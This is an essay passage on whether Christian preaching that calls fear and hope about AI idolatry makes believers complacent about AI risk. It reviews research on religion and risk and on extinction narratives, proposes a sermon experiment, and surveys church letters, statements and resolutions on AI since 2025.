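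The lower worry in Kane and Perry's result counts as harm only if people were not already worrying too much. Scientists can measure the danger of climate change fairly well, but informed people give very different estimates of the risk from AI, so worrying less about AI might make some believers' views more accurate and others' less so. People's actions are easier to judge than their level of worry, because a modest amount of testing makes sense at almost any of those estimates.

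Research suggests that some people are quietists, who accept the danger and do nothing. *Religiosity Moderates the Link between Environmental Beliefs and Pro-Environmental Support* found that beliefs about the environment were less closely tied to support for action among religious people, and attributes this to belief in a controlling God. If the same is true of AI, a poll that asks only about concern could miss the problem, because believers could be as worried as everyone else and still do less.

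In *Divine attribution?*, Djupe and Burge argue that five decades of research have produced little agreement about how religion affects environmental attitudes. They also found that some religious beliefs, such as belief in human mastery over nature, are less stable than researchers had assumed. In their data, religion affected support for government action on climate change only among people who denied that humans were responsible for it. People who accepted the science supported or opposed action for other reasons.

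Nobody can deny that humans build AI, so skeptics would probably deny instead that it could ever do much harm. If the pattern Djupe and Burge found carried over, a sermon on God's control would mainly affect people who already thought the danger was hype, and would have little effect on anyone alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face. A survey could test this guess by asking people whether they believe God is in control and whether they believe AI could do much harm.

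Religion can also increase concern. The review *Towards a psychology of religion and the environment* finds that people who believe God has made humans stewards of nature can become more committed to protecting it. A church's teaching about God's control probably matters less than the other teachings that accompany it.

A conversation about climate change comes very close to the two-sided charge. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* quotes a focus group at a church where the end times were on everyone's mind. A man the writer calls Craig warned the others to distinguish between protecting the creation and worshipping it. A woman called Julie agreed, and added that she didn't want the polar bears to die, but that their deaths were part of the world ending as it was supposed to, so people couldn't really do anything. Julie accepted a warning about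 idols and gave up in the same reply, which is what critics of the charge fear. But she gave the end times as her reason, and she may well have felt that way before Craig spoke.

### Reminders of God and willingness to take risks

The complacency objection would be stronger if thinking about God made people take more risks in general. Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015), in *Anticipating divine protection?*, proposed that it does, because people expect God to keep them safe. Across seven studies, reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that were not immoral. The risks seemed less dangerous to them, and the effect was stronger among those who saw God as a reliable protector. In an eighth study, people who were reminded of God and then took a risk that turned out badly felt more negative towards God afterwards.

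This would fit the objection almost perfectly, but other researchers couldn't reproduce it. For *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, Gervais and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated two of the studies with 1,104 people. They judged the results by four standards, one of which pooled their data with the original data, and the effect met none of them. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?* records another failure to reproduce the effect, in a collection of student replication projects.

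The idea still has some support. Gamulin's *Leap of Faith* describes a later study by Cindel White and colleagues, who took up the question because earlier results had been so unreliable, and the headline again links belief in God to risk-taking. Passing reminders of God plausibly do very little, while a person's settled belief that God will protect them may do more. That would also explain why Kane and Perry found an effect when Moore and colleagues did not. Kane and Perry told people something definite about who controls the earth, whereas a participant merely asked to think about God can think about judgment or forgiveness just as easily as protection.

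A preacher makes an explicit claim and may repeat it for half an hour, which is closer to what Kane and Perry did. So the failed replications are less reassuring to preachers than they might seem.

### Whether stories about extinction distract people

Some critics of AI doom also make empirical claims. Russell Johnson, for example, thinks warnings of doom distract the public from the harm AI is already doing. If he is right, preaching against the fear might make people more careful about present harms, and anyone who raises the complacency objection would have to count that as a benefit.

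*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

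As one would expect, the stories about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The stories didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18. Johnson's best evidence comes from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But that result just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran, and in the larger third study the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction.

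People worried more about the immediate harms, regardless of what they had read. The Quinnipiac poll found something similar two years later, when 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents. At least in America, talk of extinction does not seem to have stopped people from worrying about other harms.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought just after reading some headlines. Johnson could reasonably reply that the distraction happens in what newspapers print and what legislators have time for, and that five headlines are far less exposure than years of coverage. Testing that reply would take a study of newspapers and parliaments. Even so, the evidence is against a preacher's claim that fear of extinction makes parishioners forget about jobs, because that claim is about individuals.

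Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for groups that campaign or advise on policy, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to get people to act for long, because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't see how they fit into the story. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health did better. If this is right, most people do little about extinction whatever they believe about God, so a congregation's inaction is only weak evidence that its theology is to blame. To show that it is, we would need to find that similar people who don't go to church do more.

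### Testing the charge itself

An experiment on the charge would have to separate the accusation of idolatry from the assurance that God is in control, because Kane and Perry's result suggests that the assurance could lower concern without any help from the accusation. Researchers could recruit churchgoing adults and show each of them one of five recorded sermons, chosen at random, from the same preacher and of the same length:

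- **Gratitude.** The preacher doesn't mention AI.
- **Providence.** God governs history, so AI will not decide how it ends. The preacher says nothing about idols.
- **Idolatry of hope.** People who expect AI to save us have made a god of it.
- **The two-sided charge.** People who expect AI to save us and people who expect it to destroy us have both made a god of it.
- **The charge with a warning.** The preacher makes the same charge, then says that the danger may be real and that God often protects people through other people's care.

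The two sides disagree about how fear and precaution are connected, so the researchers would need to measure them separately. They could measure fear by asking people how often they worry about AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is. They could measure precaution by giving each person five dollars to divide among themselves, a food bank and an organisation that tests AI systems, and by offering them the chance to write to their legislator. They should ask again a month later.

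If the complacency objection is correct, people who hear the two-sided charge will be less afraid than the gratitude group and will give and write less. Safahi would presumably predict that they will be less afraid but do more, because frightened people freeze. Both could be right about different listeners. The researchers should therefore find out beforehand who already despairs about AI, since the charge might help those people but make everyone else more careless.

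The comparisons between sermons matter just as much. If the sermon on providence lowers precaution as much as the two-sided charge does, then the talk of idols isn't to blame, and the objectors are disputing a much older and more widely held doctrine. If the charge against hope does no harm, preachers could keep it, as the stronger half of the argument, and drop the charge against fear. And if a sentence or two of warning is enough to undo the harm, adding one would easily resolve the whole dispute.

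The experiment would need to be large. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation might be about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or 1,568 people, in each group. The five sermons would require 7,840 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

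Hearing a recording on a laptop isn't much like hearing one's own pastor, so a better trial would randomise whole churches. It would need more participants than one might expect, because people in the same church tend to think alike. With 100 churches, 50 people from each, and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same church, 5,000 people would provide only as much information as about 1,450 independent ones. The researchers would also need pastors willing to preach whichever sermon they drew, and a pastor who believes that fear of AI is a sin, or that it is common sense, might reasonably refuse. Their congregations might not want the sermon either. In Lifeway's survey, 42 percent of churchgoers said they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, and 43 percent said they would not.

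## What religious groups have done about AI risk since 2025

Until someone runs such a trial, we can look at what religious leaders have done in public. Since 2025, several of those who most firmly deny that AI is a god have joined campaigns to restrict it, which we would not expect if that denial made people careless about AI. However, other religious campaigners never mention idols, and both groups have mostly just signed documents.

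### The letter to President Trump

On May 21, 2025, two American evangelicals, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Moore had sat on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders behind the letter. The list of signatories under the full text (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025) is longer and includes the head of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination.

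The signers wanted Trump to convene an advisory council that included ethicists and people of faith to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted the country to build tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also told Trump that America had to win the AI race and that they didn't want the technology to slow down.

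These requests are hard to combine. Perrigo notes that Trump saw the race as a contest with China to reach AGI first. If China were close to building a machine that nobody could control, a country that had to win would be tempted to build one sooner, and the signers give no advice about that. They could answer that they meant a race to build useful tools. But they were still asking for more caution than the White House wanted, because its AI advisers mostly dismissed the idea that a system might escape human control.

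The letter appeals to providence and doesn't mention idols or worship. It tells Trump that God has made him the world's leader "for such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. Queen Esther's cousin Mordecai tells her that if she keeps silent about a planned massacre of the Jews, deliverance will come from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. Perhaps, he adds, she became queen for just this moment. Mordecai seems as sure as the quietist that his people will survive, yet he urges Esther to risk her life to save them. The signers likewise used providence as a reason to act.

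One signer was the theologian Ted Peters, who argues that people who trust technology to cure moral disease have put their faith in something finite. So at least one person who makes this charge against hope in technology also signed a request for limits, though the request did not include the charge.

The letter had help from outside the churches. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, shared it with journalists, and Perrigo saw the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety groups. Those ties are one reason to read the record cautiously, since a campaign that looks for religious allies will find the believers who already agree with it.

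### Two statements in two days

The Future of Life Institute's next campaign, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, was much stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Its preamble mentions human extinction among the possible dangers. More than 800 people had signed when it came out on October 22, 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By July 2026, the total had passed 71,000.

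The religious signers included Johnnie Moore, Paolo Benanti and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the reasons some of them gave. Moore repeated the line from May about machines that nobody can control, and added that creating superintelligent ones would be dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Kim worried that a careless race would spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering. Neither reason depends on religious belief. Another signer, Mark Beall, came closest to a religious accusation when he said that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". His complaint, like Riedener's argument about pride, is against the builders.

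Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* took Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. One leader's signature is weak evidence about so many people. But Moore was an early supporter of Trump, and a week earlier Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had attacked an Anthropic executive for warning about AI's risks and accused the company of "fear-mongering". The signature is better evidence than usual of what the signer believes, because Moore took some risk by publicly disagreeing with an administration he had backed.

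A day later, Moore and Kim signed another document, this time in Rome, where the American Security Foundation had gathered Jewish and Christian leaders. This one does mention idolatry, and Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes it: "Above all, we must refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". The signers also called for independent evaluation of AI systems and agreed on a "moral red line", that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. The Jewish signers included Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute. EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank in Washington, announced that its president, Ryan Anderson, had signed.

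This is the clearest case of people who condemn the worship of AI and also want strict rules for it. The two demands seem to support each other. The signers wrote that AI can serve humanity only if it remains a tool, and an idol is something people make and then serve, so keeping AI under control would address both concerns.

The Rome statement, however, condemns worshipping AI but not fearing it. Condemning fear too would undermine its call for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, since such a ban makes sense only if there is something to fear. The statement also isn't quite independent of the one from the day before. The two set nearly the same conditions, and at least two people signed both, so we should probably count them as one piece of evidence.

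Some signatories have continued to make the argument, though they evidently agree on a red line without agreeing on which danger matters most. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a July opinion piece for the Wall Street Journal, Kim (2026) gave this reason for joining the coalition in Rome: "We must shape AI before it shapes us." Kristine Torjesen, who signed as president of the faith and science organisation BioLogos, wrote about different dangers, including facial recognition that helps governments hunt down minorities and weapons that choose their own targets.

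### Alabama Baptists vote on both halves

One church body has adopted something close to the whole charge of idolatry, covering both fear and hope. *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (The Alabama Baptist, 2026) reports that delegates to the state convention passed a resolution on AI at their meeting on November 17 and 18, 2026. *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes the resolution at length. In it, the delegates affirm that AI is "not to be feared as a competitor to God's sovereignty", and that people shouldn't trust it as a replacement for God or for human wisdom.

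The Alabama delegates' wording about fear is better than that of Southern Baptist leaders, who said in 2019 that Christians must not fear any technological development. The delegates rule out fearing AI as God's rival, but leave people free to fear it as a danger, as they would a cracked dam.

The delegates then asked elected leaders to show "transparency, wisdom, and patience", so that AI doesn't develop faster than people can "understand, test, and govern" it. This is a mild version of what Amodei asked for in September. These delegates, at least, rejected both fear and worship of AI as a rival god while asking for precaution.

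Alabama's delegates might have passed the same resolution without the July attack, out of worry about children and chatbots. They commended the governor, the attorney general and the legislature for protecting minors and vulnerable people, and they were concerned about deception, lost jobs and overreliance. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) lists no resolution on AI from the national convention in June, before the attack, but one state's later resolution is weak evidence that the attack made the difference.

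The delegates who voted for patience also didn't have to give up anything, and no legislator has to listen to them. But the vote does show that asking for precaution is respectable among conservative Baptists who insist that AI is no rival to God.

### Bishops, summits and roundtables

The Catholic bishops of the United States have gone a little further than resolutions. In June 2025, several of their committee chairmen sent Congress a letter with ethical principles and policy recommendations (USCCB, *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). According to National Catholic Reporter, they said that human control over any weapon system was essential. In September 2026, Gina Christian's *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* described a new body to deal with AI and efforts to engage lawmakers and technology leaders. Crux's *‘Urgent need to address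 dangers’* (2026) covered a meeting the same day between the bishops' representatives and people from the AI field.

A task force takes people's time, so it is somewhat better evidence of concern than a vote. The doctrinal office of these bishops' church has called it idolatry to put AI in God's place, but that has not kept them from lobbying. A week after they announced the task force, two Catholic experts on AI told the same reporter that the industry's calls for a slowdown were worth heeding (Christian (2026), in *Experts*).

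Other church bodies have concentrated on war. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches signed a statement calling on states and technology companies to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it (Ecumenical News' *World churches body signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). In July, religious leaders were among more than 200 people at an assembly in Rome on AI and nuclear war, where they adopted a joint declaration with Nobel laureates and former heads of state (IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*, 2026). This work is also relevant to misalignment, because an AI system that no one controls would be much more dangerous with weapons than without them. And churches can oppose killing by machine without taking any view on superintelligence.

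A lot of the remaining activity is discussion:

- Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announces a programme, with support from the Future of Life Institute, to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks.
- G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026) offers draft recommendations to governments, partly to encourage talks with the Trump administration, which held the G20 presidency.
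- United Methodist News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* (2026) reports on more than 500 church leaders, from four mainline Protestant denominations, who met in Nashville in August to learn about AI and argue over its merits.

Such talk may lead to precaution, but it could also lead a church to buy a chatbot. The programme for pastors and imams is probably the most relevant to the complacency objection, because it is meant to reach congregations, where, according to the objection, the harm occurs.

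The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes a first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in May, where companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups, and notes that people who campaign for regulation and safety were sceptical. Their scepticism is understandable, because although religious leaders may have excellent advice on how a chatbot should behave, the July agents already had plenty of advice, and no one at a roundtable can make a company stop.

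### Five opinions in Evangelicals Now

On September 15, 2026, the British newspaper Evangelicals Now published the views of five Christians, four of them scientists or leaders of scientific organisations. Seventy MPs and peers from several parties had just asked the prime minister to back a bill on superintelligence and work towards an international ban.

John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that the possibility of extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do "catastrophic damage" to computer systems, especially if evil people used them. He didn't appeal to God for either opinion. A quietist who agreed with him about extinction would still have other serious harms to help prevent.

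Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, said he was a little cynical about the companies' sudden "bandwagon" of caution, which had arrived just as their investments and proposed share prices were looking shaky. This is a milder form of Johnson's argument about advertising. Merrifield added that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years. Those earlier calls are a good reason to distrust the companies' timing, but also to take the warning seriously, since the people making them had no shares to sell. Merrifield agreed that AI "potentially endangers much".

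David Watts, a biophysicist, went furthest, describing the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. He may be right that it isn't inevitable, but people campaigning for a ban must think so too. His reassurances are weaker. He says that machines need electricity and humans don't, since we survived without it for millennia. But eight billion people have never lived without it, and most cities would soon run out of clean water. He also thinks superintelligent robots, if they ever existed, would very probably split into factions and destroy each other, but humans might not be safe while they fought.

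David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, came closest to saying that it is idolatrous to ascribe godlike power to AI, whether in hope or in fear. He said that people since the Tower of Babel have used technology to find "security outside God", and he saw hype both in companies seeking money for a utopia and in politicians and media "fearful of Armageddon". But he concluded only that we need to tread carefully. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, also compared AI with Babel as an example of human overreach, and he found hope in the story because God's plans for humanity continue after it.

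Watts is the most dismissive of the five, and he doesn't accuse anyone of idolatry. Wilkinson, who comes closest to doing so, recommends care. With only five people this could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of idols were the main thing making Christians careless.

### A sermon in Orangeburg

Joseph Hutchinson is the pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, which has about 150 members. Higgins reported in the Wall Street Journal on October 11, 2026, that questions from the congregation had prompted Hutchinson to preach about AI. He began with the Book of Revelation, argued that AI has a place in the end times, and warned that "AI wants to be God". His congregation was clearly anxious about AI, though Russell Moore had asked a month earlier why no one cared about the warnings.

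Hutchinson's fear does not make AI into a god, though it might look like a perfect example of that, because saying that something wants to be God implies that it isn't. Revelation describes many powers that demand worship and are defeated. Someone who sees AI as one of them may be wrong about AI, but they have not credited it with God's power and would presumably refuse to worship it.

It is harder to say what such fear leads people to do. Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people project "doom and despair", the more others conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. If bad news about AI confirms a prophecy, people have less reason to want better news, and some may decide, like the woman in the climate focus group, that the disaster is meant to happen. Higgins instead sees the churches as a new political risk for the AI companies, because Christians seem ready to influence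 AI early. He also reports the view that many pastors are learning to speak up for their communities.

Fear of the end times might turn a congregation against OpenAI and Anthropic, and so lead it to support the laws that safety researchers want. But the same fear could also turn the congregation against an international treaty, if its members share Thiel's suspicion that such cooperation serves the Antichrist.

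### How far the cases go

| Case | Idols, or rivalry with God | View of the danger | What they did or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump | Not mentioned | Machines nobody can control | A council, limits, and victory in the race |
| Rome statement | Refuses to worship AI | Superintelligence could be unsafe | No superintelligence until it is safe and wanted |
| Alabama Baptists | AI is neither God's competitor nor a replacement | Deception, lost jobs, overreliance | Patience and testing |
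| Russell Johnson | Doom and boosterism both show faith in technology | Warnings of doom work as advertising | More attention to present harms |
| Watts | Not mentioned | Superintelligence isn't inevitable | Gave an opinion |
| Hutchinson | AI wants to be God | Part of the end times | Preached a sermon |

Most of those who make the charge of idolatry and dismiss the danger are essayists. Johnson is the clearest example, though he dismisses extinction in order to talk about jobs and the environment, so he is hardly recommending inaction. Doug Wilson is another, to the extent that he ranks idolatry above everything that worries the "professional worriers". Scott Hurd is harder to classify, because he made the charge and called godlike AI hypothetical in 2025, a year after accepting the label "AI doomer".

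The Rome statement and the Alabama vote show that believers can condemn AI idols and also ask for precautions. We can't infer from them how often believers do both, because the record consists almost entirely of people who did something. A pastor who preaches against AI idols and then takes no further action is unlikely to appear in it.

This could hide a real problem. Suppose 1,000 pastors preach the two-sided charge and five of them sign a call for limits on AI, while 10,000 other pastors never preach it and 200 of them sign. A journalist who found those five might reasonably write that making the charge is compatible with wanting action. But the pastors who make the charge would have signed at a quarter of the rate of the others, 0.5% against 2%. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could just as well point the other way.

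The cases are also poor evidence about the complacency objection, because Kim and the Alabama delegates are speakers. The objection is about how listeners act after a sermon, which nobody records.
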